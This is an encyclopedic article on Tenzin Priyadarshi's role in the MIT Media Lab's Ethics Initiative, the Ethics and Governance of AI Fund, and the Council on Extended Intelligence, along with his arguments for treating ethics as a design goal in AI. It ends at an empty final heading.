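# Tenzin Priyadarshi and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at MIT and Harvard

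## How Priyadarshi came to the Media Lab and the Fund was set up

Tenzin Priyadarshi is an Indian Buddhist monk and philosopher who directed an ethics programme at the Media Lab, an interdisciplinary research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in the second half of the 2010s. He was also one of eight principals of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund (the Fund), which its donors announced on 10 January 2017 with $27 million in funding. The Fund paid for research, teaching and advocacy on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) until 2022. Most of its money went to the Media Lab and to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which the donors called the Fund's anchor institutions.

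Priyadarshi comes from the Vaishali district of Bihar and entered a Buddhist monastery at ten. The Dalai Lama ordained him. He earned his first degree at Le Moyne College in New York State, became MIT's first Buddhist chaplain in 2002, and finished graduate studies in the comparative philosophy of religion at Harvard in 2003. In 2009 he founded the Dalai Lama Center for Ethics and Transformative Values at MIT, a think tank that designs programmes in secular ethics and has six Nobel Peace laureates as founding members. His biographies differ in places. His MIT Media Lab staff page, *Priyadarshi Shukla*, credits him with a Harvard education and degrees ranging from philosophy to physics to international relations, while a longer online biography says he studied physics and international relations at Le Moyne.

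Joi Ito directed the Media Lab, which had 27 research groups and more than 470 projects at the start of 2017. One project, the Moral Machine website, already dealt with the ethics of machines. It asked the public whether a self-driving car should save its passengers or certain pedestrians when it cannot save both, and had collected 2.5 million responses, according to Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, which accompanied the launch. At Harvard, the Berkman Klein Center studied the internet and its effects on society. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, had co-founded it, and Urs Gasser was its executive director. The two institutions were already working together on Assembly, a programme in which technology professionals took a three-week course at Harvard and then spent twelve weeks developing cybersecurity projects.

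### The Ethics Initiative and the Fund

Priyadarshi's programme at the Media Lab, the Ethics Initiative, was separate from the Fund and covered more than AI. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics Initiative* page gives its mission as critical conversations on "ethics, wellbeing, and human flourishing". Priyadarshi was its director, and the dates usually given, 2015 to 2019, come from the longer biography. Other sources support only the middle of that span. Knight Foundation gave him the title at the launch in January 2017, and Berggruen Institute's *Tenzin Priyadarshi*, a short profile from his 2017–18 fellowship, also gives it. When the Media Lab stopped hosting the programme, the Dalai Lama Center took over the work.

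The Fund was a pool of money with a small organisation to distribute it. It ran from 2017 to 2022. The Miami Foundation administered it, and Tim Hwang, who had no post in Priyadarshi's programme, directed it. Its organisers later renamed it the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which made its name even more similar to that of Priyadarshi's programme.

Priyadarshi belonged to both a project and a research group at the Media Lab that had similar names. The Ethics Initiative's project was called "AI Ethics and Governance", and the research group that worked on the Fund's behalf was called "Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence". MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* page explicitly links that group to the Fund and to the Berkman Klein Center. The MIT Media Lab lists Priyadarshi on the Ethics Initiative's project with one colleague, Iyad Rahwan, who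 led the laboratory's work on the ethics of self-driving cars. MIT Media Lab records also list him as one of twelve past members of the Fund's group, along with Ito, Zittrain and Rahwan. Both lists name him as Priyadarshi Shukla, former Strategic Initiatives Advisor, so a search for "Tenzin" misses them. The lists show that he was part of the Fund's work at MIT, but not what he did there.

### From an email to a symposium

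The connection between Priyadarshi and the Media Lab began in 2013, when Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay and later a donor to the Fund, suggested by email that Ito look Priyadarshi up. Omidyar was a friend from Ito's short time at Tufts University. Ito and Priyadarshi met and decided to teach a class together, "Principles of Awareness", which had just held its first session when Ito gave this account on his website in September 2014.

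The email shows that Omidyar, Ito and Priyadarshi knew one another well before the Fund existed, and that Omidyar thought highly enough of Priyadarshi to recommend him. A little over three years later, Omidyar's philanthropic firm put $10 million into the Fund, and all three became principals. But the email is not evidence that anyone was planning a fund in 2013. Ito's account is about meditation, gurus and the wish to learn by teaching, and does not mention AI.

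According to the longer biography, the main source for this period, Priyadarshi began programmes on the ethics and governance of new technologies in 2013, focusing on AI and the gene-editing method CRISPR. The Media Lab then invited him to join, and in 2015 he became a Director's Fellow there and head of the Ethics Initiative. Disruptor Awards' *The Venerable Tenzin Priyadarshi*, a profile from January 2017, lists both titles, so the posts are not in doubt. The 2013 start is harder to check. Ito, who met him at about that time, introduced him to readers as a mindfulness teacher who ran the Dalai Lama Center.

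The earliest dated event linking Priyadarshi's programme, the Ethics Initiative, to AI is a symposium it organised at the Media Lab in April 2016. MIT Media Lab's *AI Ethics and Governance* page describes the symposium as a high-level meeting between academics and industry leaders working on AI, but does not list the speakers or describe what they discussed. The meeting took place nine months before the launch, in which the Media Lab became an anchor institution.

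The timing fits what the Fund's backers remembered. Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the Fund's results for the research firm Caribou Digital in 2022, date its planning to 2016. That year, large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, and the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in software that American courts used to assess defendants. Martin Tisné of Luminate, the Omidyar organisation that the evaluators list as a donor, recalled a field that was moving fast and "hadn't taken shape at all".

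### The launch on 10 January 2017

The money came from five sources, whose commitments Omidyar Network (2017) listed in its press release: $10 million from Omidyar Network, $10 million from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, $5 million from the Knight Foundation, and $1 million each from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta. These commitments total $27 million. Etulain and colleagues report that $26 million was raised and omit Pallotta, without explaining the difference.

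The donors wanted to bring the humanities and social sciences into the development of AI. They stressed applied research and education, and hoped to improve public understanding. They listed several questions for the Fund, including how to explain a complex field to outsiders, how to build moral values into a technology from the design stage, and how to hold automated systems to account without stopping engineers from inventing and profiting. Alberto Ibargüen, the president of the Knight Foundation, argued that "even algorithms have parents" and that parents pass on their values. Zittrain was concerned that judgment was shifting away from people. He thought this sometimes freed them for better things and sometimes removed big decisions from human understanding and accountability.

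A monk fits among the people the donors wanted to involve. Omidyar Network argued that AI has a "pervasive but often concealed impact" on the news people see, the loans they get and the jobs they do, so engineers and companies should not shape it alone. It wanted social scientists, ethicists, philosophers, faith leaders, economists, lawyers and policymakers to take part. The Berkman Klein Center and Harvard Law School used almost the same sentence in their own announcements. In the FAQ, Knight Foundation added that AI would affect people "in deeply human ways" and was more than a problem for computer science. In MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics*, Rahwan similarly called for all of society, including faith leaders, to be in the "control loop" of these systems, the cycle in which people watch what a machine does and correct it.

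So faith leaders were included for breadth. Nobody at the launch explained what a religious thinker might know about AI that a philosopher would not, and faith leaders got no separate programme or seat.

Nor did the main announcements mention Priyadarshi. His name is missing from the releases of Omidyar Network, MIT, the Berkman Klein Center and Harvard Law School, all of which found room for quotations from others or for long lists of disciplines. It appears in the FAQ, where Knight Foundation set out the principals in six entries:

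- Alberto Ibargüen, president of the Knight Foundation
- Reid Hoffman
- Pierre Omidyar
- Joi Ito, director of the Media Lab, and Tenzin Priyadarshi, director of its Ethics Initiative
- Urs Gasser and Jonathan Zittrain of the Berkman Klein Center
- Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland

Three of the eight represented donors, four represented the anchor institutions, and Citron came from outside both groups. Priyadarshi was listed with Ito under the Media Lab, with the title he held there. Knight Foundation did not mention his vows or the Dalai Lama Center. On paper, he was a principal as the Media Lab's second representative, but he was also the only religious figure on the list, and Knight Foundation had just called for faith leaders. It promised to expand the group and make it more diverse.

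### Who ran the Fund

According to Omidyar Network's release, the donors and the two anchor institutions would form a governing board to distribute awards. MIT News described it as a small board of leaders from each foundation and institution, and reported that a group of expert advisers would follow. Candidates for that group included Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies.

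The documents that Etulain and colleagues cite suggest that the principals had a real role in the first months. The Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center submitted a joint funding proposal dated 12 April 2017, and on 1 June they addressed a covering memo to the "Ethics and Governance of AI Fund Principals". Half of the principals, including Priyadarshi, worked for the two institutions requesting the money. The donors had designed it that way, since they chose the anchor institutions before they announced the Fund, but it meant that those principals were not independent judges of the largest grants.

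A more formal structure followed in October 2017, when a steering committee of 18 people, six of them with a vote, began advising on procedures and the choice of grantees. It hired Hwang to coordinate project selection with the two anchor institutions and to oversee all the grants. Hwang came from Google, where, VentureBeat reported, he had led the public policy arm's work on AI and machine learning for two years. The committee wanted quick decisions without an elaborate selection process, in what the evaluators call a "Silicon Valley mindset". Some decisions had been made before the committee existed. The Berkman Klein Center's first-year grant agreement, for example, is dated 18 September 2017.

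No known record shows that Priyadarshi sat on this committee. Etulain and colleagues give its size but don't name its members, and although they interviewed both Ito and Zittrain, their account of how the Fund worked doesn't mention Priyadarshi. The six votes may have belonged to the four donors in the evaluators' count plus the two anchor institutions, or to the six entries on the list of principals. In either case the Media Lab had one vote, and Ito, as its director, was more likely to cast it. Priyadarshi could have held one of the twelve seats without a vote. He was a fellow at Stanford University that academic year, which would have made regular work at MIT harder but probably wouldn't have kept him off a committee.

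### "Co-founder", and the date 2015

The longer biography calls Priyadarshi a co-founder of the Fund. At the launch, nobody used that word for any individual. According to Omidyar Network's release, the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, Hoffman "and others" formed the Fund, and the Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center were its founding institutions. According to the Berkman Klein Center's later *Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative* page, the two institutions launched it in 2017. The published commitments list no money from Priyadarshi, and he did not head either institution.

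His other biographies, on the websites of the Berkman Klein Center, the Media Lab and the Berggruen Institute, don't say that he founded the Fund. Berkman Klein, which was well placed to know, describes him as director of the Ethics Initiative and head of the Dalai Lama Center and lists two fellowships. The documents support calling him a "principal" of the Fund. If "co-founder" means one of the people the Fund presented as its principals when it launched, he qualifies, but so do Citron, Gasser and the other five.

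The wording of the page about the April 2016 symposium is a better argument for a founding role. That page describes a project that would support outside scholars, fund engineers and build a "network of people and institutions who are working to steer AI" in ethical directions. The same eleven-word phrase appears in Knight Foundation's FAQ. A programme inside a laboratory does not normally plan to finance social scientists and lawyers elsewhere, so the project looks very much like an early form of the Fund, and its two listed members were Rahwan and Priyadarshi. The page refers to the symposium in the past tense, so somebody wrote or revised it after April 2016, but it doesn't show whether that was before or after January 2017. If it was before, the Fund took language, and perhaps a plan, from Priyadarshi's programme, but if it was after, the programme may have borrowed from the Fund.

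The claim about 2015 is less well supported. The longer biography describes Priyadarshi's programme as a precursor to the creation of the Fund "in 2015", but every launch document gives the date as January 2017. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative also gave 2017 as its starting year, and Etulain and colleagues found the idea still taking shape in 2016. The same passage names the "Hewlett-Packard Foundation" as a supporter, but the donor was the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, so the biography's details on the Fund need checking.

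The 2015 date most likely refers to the start of the Ethics Initiative. The same biography says Priyadarshi joined the Media Lab and began to direct that programme in 2015, and somebody who saw the Fund as an outgrowth of it could easily have confused the two start dates. Ito, Omidyar and Priyadarshi may also have discussed a fund that early, since they had known one another for two years by then. No dated document records such a conversation, and the earliest firm sign of joint planning with academics and industry is the symposium of April 2016.

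## The projects and courses of the Media Lab's Ethics Initiative

The Ethics Initiative aimed to create "collaborative platforms for scientists, engineers, artists, and policy makers" who would, in the MIT Media Lab's words, "optimize designing for humanity". Its mission statement does not mention AI.

Priyadarshi worked from the Director's Office, according to his MIT Media Lab staff entry. Professors such as Rahwan had research groups with their own students and staff, but no known record shows that Priyadarshi had one. MIT Media Lab's *MIT Reports to the President 2018–2019* still calls him director of the Ethics Initiative in describing a talk in April 2019, which supports the end date in his longer biography. The same report describes 22 of the laboratory's research projects from that year, none of which can be identified as an Ethics Initiative project.

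The programme's archive at the MIT Media Lab holds eleven projects, on subjects ranging from self-driving cars and sentencing software to leadership training. One of them, (Im)possible Baby, is a speculative design project meant to start discussions about social, cultural and ethical questions. Nine of the eleven carry a notice that the Dalai Lama Center is continuing the work. These include projects that Rahwan's and Ito's teams carried out, so the notice doesn't show who did the original work. The membership lists are more useful for this, and they include Priyadarshi on projects that trained people or brought them together, while the projects with published research belonged to other teams.

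### The projects that Priyadarshi worked on

"AI Ethics and Governance", which Priyadarshi shared with Rahwan, had the most ambitious plans. It was supposed to build a network, pay outside scholars and investigate the social effects of AI as the technology spread. It covered both general AI and specialised systems, which do one kind of task. The MIT Media Lab hoped to fund engineers who would help define the public interest "through the code they write and machines they build". The only documented result is the symposium of April 2016, and there is no known paper or grant in the project's name. By October 2017, however, researchers at Harvard and MIT were citing the project's web page as a description of the two universities' joint work on AI, so people close to that work did not clearly distinguish Priyadarshi's project from the research that the Fund supported.

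The MIT Media Lab's *Gene Editing and Biomedical Ethics* page lists two people, Priyadarshi and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his work on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Esvelt's work was relevant to the project because a gene drive can affect people who never agreed to its release. His involvement supports the longer biography's statement that Priyadarshi's programmes dealt with CRISPR. No publication, event or course from the project has been found.

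*Ethics and Empathy Learning* was the project most clearly Priyadarshi's own, as he is the only person the MIT Media Lab lists on it. Its page describes new tools and teaching methods for introducing ethics in a "non-prescriptive" way, which presumably means helping pupils reason about values without telling them which to hold. The project worked with middle and high schools on lessons that combined critical thinking with hands-on workshops, and was also meant for government bodies, including the police. It designed apps and games with partners such as the broadcasters WGBH and Televisa, the MasterCard Foundation and Hopelab. Organisations in the United States, Mexico, Colombia, India and parts of Africa had used its programmes, but there are no published figures on how many pupils took part or what they learned.

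Transformative Leadership was a similar programme for adults in business, government and law enforcement. Participants were asked to compare their professional values with their personal ones and practise reflecting on both. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Transformative Leadership* page, the programme had methods for tracking whether participants changed over time and what they then did for their organisations. These methods could have been used to test whether the training worked, but no results are known. MIT's business school, Sloan, and the Media Lab's Open Leadership programme offered parts of the course.

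Transformative Leadership was a Dalai Lama Center programme. The Center's 2015 brochure, *Transformative Leadership*, presents it under the Center's name and address and does not mention the Media Lab. Hopelab's *Dalai Lama Center for Ethics and Transformative Values* page also describes the Center as its partner on Mitra, an app for training leaders to act with integrity, which Hopelab created with the Transformative Leadership programme. Priyadarshi ran both the Center and the Ethics Initiative, so he could easily have brought an existing course into the laboratory. The school project may also have come from the Center. His Berkman Klein Center profile credits the Dalai Lama Center with programmes in eight countries, and the two training projects covered at least five countries and parts of Africa.

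### The courses

Principles of Awareness, the class that Priyadarshi and Ito began teaching in autumn 2014, is the best-documented part of his work at the Media Lab. It started from a list of questions about whether self-awareness is a default state or has to be cultivated, whether it can improve performance and wellbeing, and whether it is related to happiness. The questions closest to the later programme were whether technology helps or hinders awareness, and whether there is "an ethical framework for our capacity to be aware".

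Students were supposed to find answers by experiment. Each kept an open lab book, a record of methods and results that others could read, and regularly presented findings to the class. For the final project, they evaluated tools, techniques and interfaces meant to improve performance or wellbeing through awareness. Meetings combined lectures and discussions with practice, which Ito said would range "from meditation to hacking". Some students had never meditated, while others prayed regularly or already knew several kinds of mindfulness practice.

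In his account of the first session, Ito recalls a student asking what he meant by the "there" he kept mentioning. Ito realised that he meant the place a person reaches in meditation, which might be bliss or even enlightenment. Priyadarshi quickly stepped in and said that the class should not concentrate on getting "there", because everyone would then want to, and that was not the point. Ito agreed. Priyadarshi's advice was in tension with the course's final project, which asked students to judge techniques by their effect on performance.

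By October 2016 the programme had more to offer. Slotnick (2016), in *Ethics*, a short post on the Media Lab's website, listed four items:

- Principles of Awareness, with Ito and Priyadarshi
- Empathy, a course with the composer Tod Machover and his research group, Opera of the Future
- Designs on Awareness, with the laboratory's Playful Systems group
- Group Eudaemonia, a series of activities on wellbeing and happiness, named after the Greek word for flourishing

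None of them was about AI, although the Fund's launch was only three months away. On 24 January 2017, two weeks after the launch, Priyadarshi and the choreographer Karole Armitage taught a class at the Media Lab that was not about AI either. *Past Events 2017*, from the Dalai Lama Center for Ethics and Transformative Values, lists it as "Meditation, Aesthetics, and Expression". Priyadarshi's known teaching at MIT was about attention, feeling and conduct, and there is no known record of him teaching a course on the ethics of AI there.

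The Empathy course is probably the one described on an undated MIT Media Lab page, *Empathy, 8th Art, And The Future Of Experience*. Machover taught it with Meejin Yoon, the head of MIT's architecture department. Graduate students were to develop ideas and prototypes for a World Expo pavilion that would produce "profound levels of empathy" in every visitor, especially the young. They studied earlier examples from art and architecture, along with technology for measuring how individuals and crowds respond. According to the course description, empathy is a remedy for prejudice and misunderstanding, and the course would explore how a public experience could create it on a very large scale.

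Machover and Yoon led the course, and Priyadarshi was one of several experts who helped teach it. Others included Rosalind Picard, who led the laboratory's research on computers and emotion, and Allegra Libonati of the American Repertory Theater. The course page gives Priyadarshi's title as director of the Dalai Lama Center and does not mention the Ethics Initiative, so the course may date from before he took charge of the initiative. Machover's group also had a related research project, *Empathy and the future of experience*, with nine listed members. It credits Yoon and the class as contributors but does not list Priyadarshi.

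### Self-driving cars and the Moral Machine

The best-known research in the archive is on self-driving cars. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* page credits it to Scalable Cooperation, Rahwan's research group. The project's premise is that self-driving cars should prevent many accidents, but some of the remaining ones will force a choice about whom to put at risk, and somebody has to write the rule for that choice in advance. Manufacturers and regulators would therefore need experimental ethics, which studies moral judgment by testing how people decide.

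The group's main experiment was the Moral Machine website, where visitors had to choose between two outcomes. The people at risk varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were crossing the road legally. Some of the potential victims were pets. The researchers compared a very large number of answers to estimate how much each feature mattered.

The main paper, published in *Nature* in October 2018, drew on almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their strength varied from place to place, and the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The researchers compared the answers with the 2017 rules of a German government commission, which said that cars must not choose between victims by age or sex.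 The paper came out more than a year after the commission finished, and it showed that the rules conflicted with the widespread public preference for saving the young.

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected that the website had created some of these preferences by forcing people to choose. When they let people say that a car should treat everyone equally, most did. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to base policy on the results, because a person who has to pick between an old man and a young one may not want the car to consider age at all. It matters less for the finding that people would rather save more lives, which does not depend on ranking kinds of people. Rahwan and his co-authors published a reply in *Nature* in 2020.

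As far as the documents show, Priyadarshi had very little to do with the Moral Machine. The Max Planck page lists nine publications on the ethics of self-driving cars, from a 2016 article in *Science* to the 2020 reply, and he is not an author of any of them. None of the talks and conversations that the MIT Media Lab attached to his staff page is about the Moral Machine. The project description in the Ethics Initiative's archive seems to come from Rahwan's team. Its opening is almost word for word the same as the one on the Max Planck page, which describes the Moral Machine without mentioning the Ethics Initiative.

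The remaining connections are institutional. Rahwan and Priyadarshi shared a project, and the Ethics Initiative included the car research in its archive. The MIT Media Lab also added an item to the programme's page about scientists studying how human drivers make decisions in collisions. The two men may well have discussed the moral questions, but there is no evidence that Priyadarshi helped to design the experiment or interpret its results.

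### Where the programme and the Fund overlapped

Two more projects in the archive are about examining algorithms from outside, which was also one of the Fund's concerns. MIT Media Lab's *Humanizing AI in Law (HAL)* page describes a plan to lay the technical and legal groundwork for a due-process framework. It would let people audit and improve AI systems' decisions as the systems changed over time. The project focused on software that helps judges sentence criminal defendants.

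The project led to a paper by five of its six members, including Ito and Zittrain. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) wanted to change what such software is for. Courts generally use it to predict who will commit another crime or miss a hearing, but even an accurate prediction may not show a judge what to do other than detain the person. The paper proposes using causal models instead, which try to separate the causes of an outcome from things that merely correlate with it, in order to find out what help or change would make a bad outcome less likely.

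The Fund supported work on the same idea. Under its later name, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, it described a grant for research on risk assessment in bail decisions that also paid for a collaboration with Media Lab researchers on "intervention over prediction". The description does not name the HAL project, but the phrase is nearly the paper's title, and the collaboration was with the same laboratory. This is the strongest sign that the Fund paid for research that the Ethics Initiative also counted as its own. Priyadarshi is not among the six people the MIT Media Lab lists on HAL.

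TuringBox, a platform for testing AI systems, came from Rahwan's group. MIT Media Lab's *TuringBox* page describes it as a two-sided marketplace. Contributors upload either algorithms or software that interacts with AI systems already in use online, and examiners test them. An examiner might feed the same photographs to several image-recognition systems and compare the answers, or set a task and invite contributors to write new algorithms for it. Examiners study only a system's inputs and outputs, so nobody needs to see how it works inside. Both sides earn reputation points, which are meant to encourage them to take part.

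In *TuringBox*, a 2018 paper for a major AI conference, Epstein, Payne and colleagues explained why researchers needed such a platform. Few computer scientists shared their code. The paper cited a study in which only 6% of 400 authors at two leading conferences had done so. Companies kept their models and training data private, and researchers who got access could often study only one or two systems at a time. The platform would let them compare a whole class of products. It checked that each uploaded program ran correctly on dummy data, then kept it in a secure environment so that it could not misuse the server.

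The paper offered two demonstrations. In one, users could check whether commercial image-recognition systems treated people differently according to body type. In the other, they could swap words such as "white" and "black" in a large collection of texts and see whether sentiment-analysis software rated the texts differently. Both are good tests because everything except the feature being tested can stay roughly the same. But the paper describes how the tests would work without giving results, and it doesn't show that outside researchers had adopted the platform. In *Machine Behavior*, Rahwan lists one other TuringBox-related paper from 2018, "Closing the AI Knowledge Gap".

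Rahwan, whose TuringBox project is in the Ethics Initiative's archive, also belonged to the Fund's research group at MIT. It is less certain that the Fund paid for TuringBox, because Epstein and colleagues do not name a funder in their paper. Priyadarshi is not among the paper's ten authors or the nine people the MIT Media Lab lists for the project. TuringBox is also one of the two archived projects without the notice about the Dalai Lama Center, which makes sense because Rahwan's group built the software and it had little in common with the Center's courses.

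## The Council on Extended Intelligence and Priyadarshi's public case for ethics in AI

While Priyadarshi directed the Ethics Initiative, he helped lead the Council on Extended Intelligence, an international group that the Media Lab founded with IEEE, the world's largest professional body for engineers. The council's members saw intelligence as something that people, institutions and machines produce together. In the same years, Priyadarshi argued in talks and interviews that ethics should be a design goal rather than a final check by a company's lawyers.

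### The Council's short history

On 19 December 2017, Priyadarshi and Ito joined a public panel at the Media Lab called "Searching for the Spirit in the Machine" (MIT Media Lab, *MLTalks—Transhumanism*, 2017). Martha Minow, a former dean of Harvard Law School, led the conversation. The other speakers were Tegmark and Eric Salobir, a Catholic priest whose research network connects scientists with religious communities. The planned topic was whether different belief systems lead to different futures for a humanity that upgrades itself with machines. The Media Lab lists the panel among its online videos, but there is no known transcript of what Priyadarshi said.

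The next day, a group of thinkers met and worked out the basis of the Council on Extended Intelligence in "a few hours", according to its February 2019 report, *The Case for Extended Intelligence*. They discussed human intelligence in an age of fast computers, the handling of personal data, and how to measure progress. A footnote in *A Vision for Responsible Participant Design*, the text of the Council's website, traces these three priorities to an earlier paper that Konstantinos Karachalios, the head of IEEE's standards association, submitted to a conference in Paris that October.

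IEEE and the Media Lab launched the Council on 22 June 2018 with about 50 members. The website later listed more than 80, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang, and four of the Fund's eight principals: Ito, Gasser, Zittrain and Priyadarshi. IEEE's launch announcement quoted Ito and two people from IEEE but did not mention Priyadarshi. Three project teams started work: one on explaining extended intelligence, one on a model data policy, and one on a wellbeing indicator for governments and organisations. The Council also held a plenary in Dubai on 9 February 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum's *IEEE Council on Extended Intelligence, WPF Delegate* (2019).

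The 2019 report names six leaders: Ito, Karachalios, executive director John Havens, the Harvard doctoral student Andre Uhl, the data entrepreneur Katryna Dow, and Priyadarshi. Havens, Uhl and Dow each co-wrote a section. Ito and Karachalios contributed opening statements and an essay quoted in the section on extended intelligence. Priyadarshi's only visible contribution is a three-sentence comment on wellbeing. He said that people have defined illness so thoroughly that they struggle to picture the best possible health, whereas Buddhist training aims "not just to remove toxic factors, but to increase virtuous states". The comment suits the passage it appears in, which is about why progress is more than the absence of harm, but it doesn't show that he shaped the passage.

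The Council promised to publish responses to a public survey by summer 2019 and a follow-up report at the end of that year. Neither seems to have appeared. Its website has only the February report and a promise of more work "later in 2019". Ito is the only member listed there without a job or affiliation, which suggests that somebody edited the list after he resigned from MIT that September. The last trace of the Council is from 2020, when a moderator at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum introduced Havens as its executive director, according to the transcript of *OF42 Personal Sovereignty* (2020). There is no known announcement that the Council closed.

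### What the Council meant by extended intelligence

On its website, the Council starts from the hypothesis that ideas, analysis and action do not form in any one "collection of neurons or code". A medical diagnosis, for example, may depend on a doctor, a scanner, software trained on old scans and the hospital's rules about who gets a second opinion. Improving diagnoses would require studying all of these together, because more accurate software might change little if doctors ignore it.

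In its 2019 report, the Council instead defined extended intelligence as "the awareness resulting from values-driven participant design" among individuals, institutions and technology, with human and environmental flourishing as the priority. This makes the term an ideal rather than a description. A social media company and its users already form an extended intelligence under the website's hypothesis, but not under the report's definition, because the users had no part in the design. The Council called its framing a first attempt, and its members disagreed about the basics. Edson Prestes, a Brazilian computer scientist, wanted to keep the word "intelligence" for humans and speak of machines' "capabilities", which became the report's usage. Hruy Tsegaye, who founded iCog Labs, thought a future general AI could be both emotionally and rationally intelligent.

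The Council mainly objected to "reductionism", by which it meant limiting a technology's ambitions to the interests of the few communities that conceived it. It also used the word for statistics that hide what matters. The report illustrates this with sixteen graphs that all have a correlation of 0.5. In one the data follow a curve, in another they fall into two separate groups, and in a third a single outlier distorts the trend.

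The remedy for narrow goals was participatory design, in which the people who will live with a system help decide what problem it should solve before engineers settle on a solution. Mahmud Farooque of Arizona State University acknowledged the criticism that experts had framed the questions in his earlier consultations and the public had joined only to deliberate. The Council planned to let citizens help write the questions in a project on the future of the internet, with pilots in twelve cities.

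The Council also wanted people to control their "digital twins", the records that their purchases, searches and movements leave behind. It said people should be able to see this data, have it forgotten and renegotiate its use. In a submission to Britain's data protection regulator, the Council recommended that every child have personal, machine-readable privacy terms, written by the child or a parent. Members differed on the underlying principle. Alex Pentland of the Media Lab compared rights over data to ownership rights over physical things, while Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, thought the real struggle was for autonomy from commercial interests.

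The Council's third proposal was to measure progress by more than money. According to the report, Canada's gross domestic product grew more than five times as fast between 1980 and 2015 as the country's total wealth, which includes natural resources and people's skills. The Council suggested software to help officials compare existing indicators, and automated assessments of mental health based on wearable sensors, social media and phone use. These assessments are hard to reconcile with the Council's attack on surveillance. It asked researchers to respect privacy when using phone records, but did not explain who would control readings of a person's mental state.

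### Priyadarshi's talks as director

Priyadarshi's best-documented talk took place at Cannes Lions, an advertising festival, on 19 June 2017. He discussed AI in marketing with Astrid Boutaud of the drug company Sanofi and Jason Jercinovic of the advertising group Havas. According to adobo magazine's *Cannes Lions 2017* (2017), he treated ethics as a form of optimization and asked how to design AI for the greater good "such that you have the least regret".

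He also argued that the law was not enough. MediaPost's *Ethics And Technology* quoted him as saying that companies that adopt ethics just to be compliant "will always find loopholes". He asked how much biased data was driving algorithms that ordinary people could not inspect. As a precaution, he wanted to keep a human in the loop and prevent machines from overwriting themselves.

His main example came from MIT's research on self-driving cars, probably the work Rahwan and his co-authors published in *Science* in 2016. Most people thought the car should sacrifice itself and its driver to save a group of pedestrians, but said they would not buy such a car. Priyadarshi concluded, according to MediaPost's *Cannes Opens By Posing Life Or Death Debate For AI-Enabled Marketing*, that nobody had settled who should take responsibility for such decisions. The example also makes it harder to design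 ethics into products, since customers may refuse to buy the design they consider right.

Priyadarshi then gave two talks during his fellowship year at Stanford, when, according to the Berggruen Institute, he was developing a framework for the ethics and governance of AI. The first, "Ethics as Optimization", was on 30 January 2018 at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Its published description, *Ethics as Optimization* (Priyadarshi, 2018), lists ethics, governance and moral purpose as topics but contains no argument. Four days later he spoke on "Ethics, Empathy and Extended Intelligence" at an academic conference on AI, ethics and society. His abstract, in AIES's *Invited Talks* (2018), is mostly questions, including whether it would help to define AI in a "non-reductionist" way or as extended intelligence. He was therefore using the Council's vocabulary in public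 more than four months before its launch.

Priyadarshi made a fuller argument in an interview with the Finnish newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* (Nissinen, 2017). He said that the loss of human life restrains most societies from going to war, and he wondered whether a country would be as reluctant to fight if it could send robots and the only people on the battlefield were civilians. A robot could follow every rule of combat and still make a country less reluctant to fight, so a legal check on the finished weapon would not reveal this effect.

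### Ethics as a goal of the design

Priyadarshi explained his reasoning most fully in two podcast interviews after he had left the Media Lab. In one, published in March 2022 and transcribed in the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Tech on Earth Episode Transcripts*, he said that companies usually design a product around certain data and an efficiency target, have a compliance team look for legal problems, release it, and fix it if something goes wrong. He objected that a technology that spreads quickly also spreads its damage quickly, and that some releases cannot be undone. He argued that it would be cheaper and safer to ask what could go wrong socially, as well as legally, while the design can still be changed.

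Priyadarshi's second reason concerned the purpose of ethics. He preferred to ask which guidelines would nurture wellbeing for as many people as possible, whereas people have mostly understood ethics as a list of things not to do. Prohibitions rule out the worst designs, but they do not help anyone choose among the rest.

Social media is a good test, and Priyadarshi called it a cautionary tale in a talk described in *DenAI Summit The monk the mayor and the ethical mandate* (2025). Suppose a video service can choose between three legal ways of recommending clips. It scores each from 0 to 10 for engagement (how much people watch) and for its effect on viewers' wellbeing. The numbers here are invented.

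| Recommender | Engagement | Wellbeing | Best if wellbeing's weight is | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | below 43% | 6 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 43% to 67% | 3 |
| C | 3 | 8 | above 67% | 7 |

If ethics is only a legal limit, the company picks A, because all three options are legal and A keeps people watching longest. If wellbeing is a goal, the company gives it a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and picks the option with the highest total of (1 − *w*) × engagement + *w* × wellbeing. Any of the three can then score highest, so describing ethics as optimization doesn't determine the choice until somebody sets *w*.

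Priyadarshi's phrase "least regret" suggests one way to choose without knowing the right weight. In decision theory, regret is the gap between the option a person chose and the one that would have been best. Whatever the correct weight is, B is at most 3 points short of the best option, while A could be 6 short and C 7, so a cautious company would pick B. Priyadarshi may have meant regret only in the everyday sense, though. The method also still depends on how somebody scored wellbeing.

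A constraint could also lead to B if a regulator required a wellbeing score of at least 5. The company would then have no reason to exceed the minimum, which supports Priyadarshi's preference for goals. But a minimum has the advantage that the company cannot go below it, however much engagement it would gain. At Cannes, Priyadarshi demanded human oversight and a ban on self-modifying machines, which are firm limits of this kind, so he did not want to replace every constraint with a goal.

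### Who sets the weights

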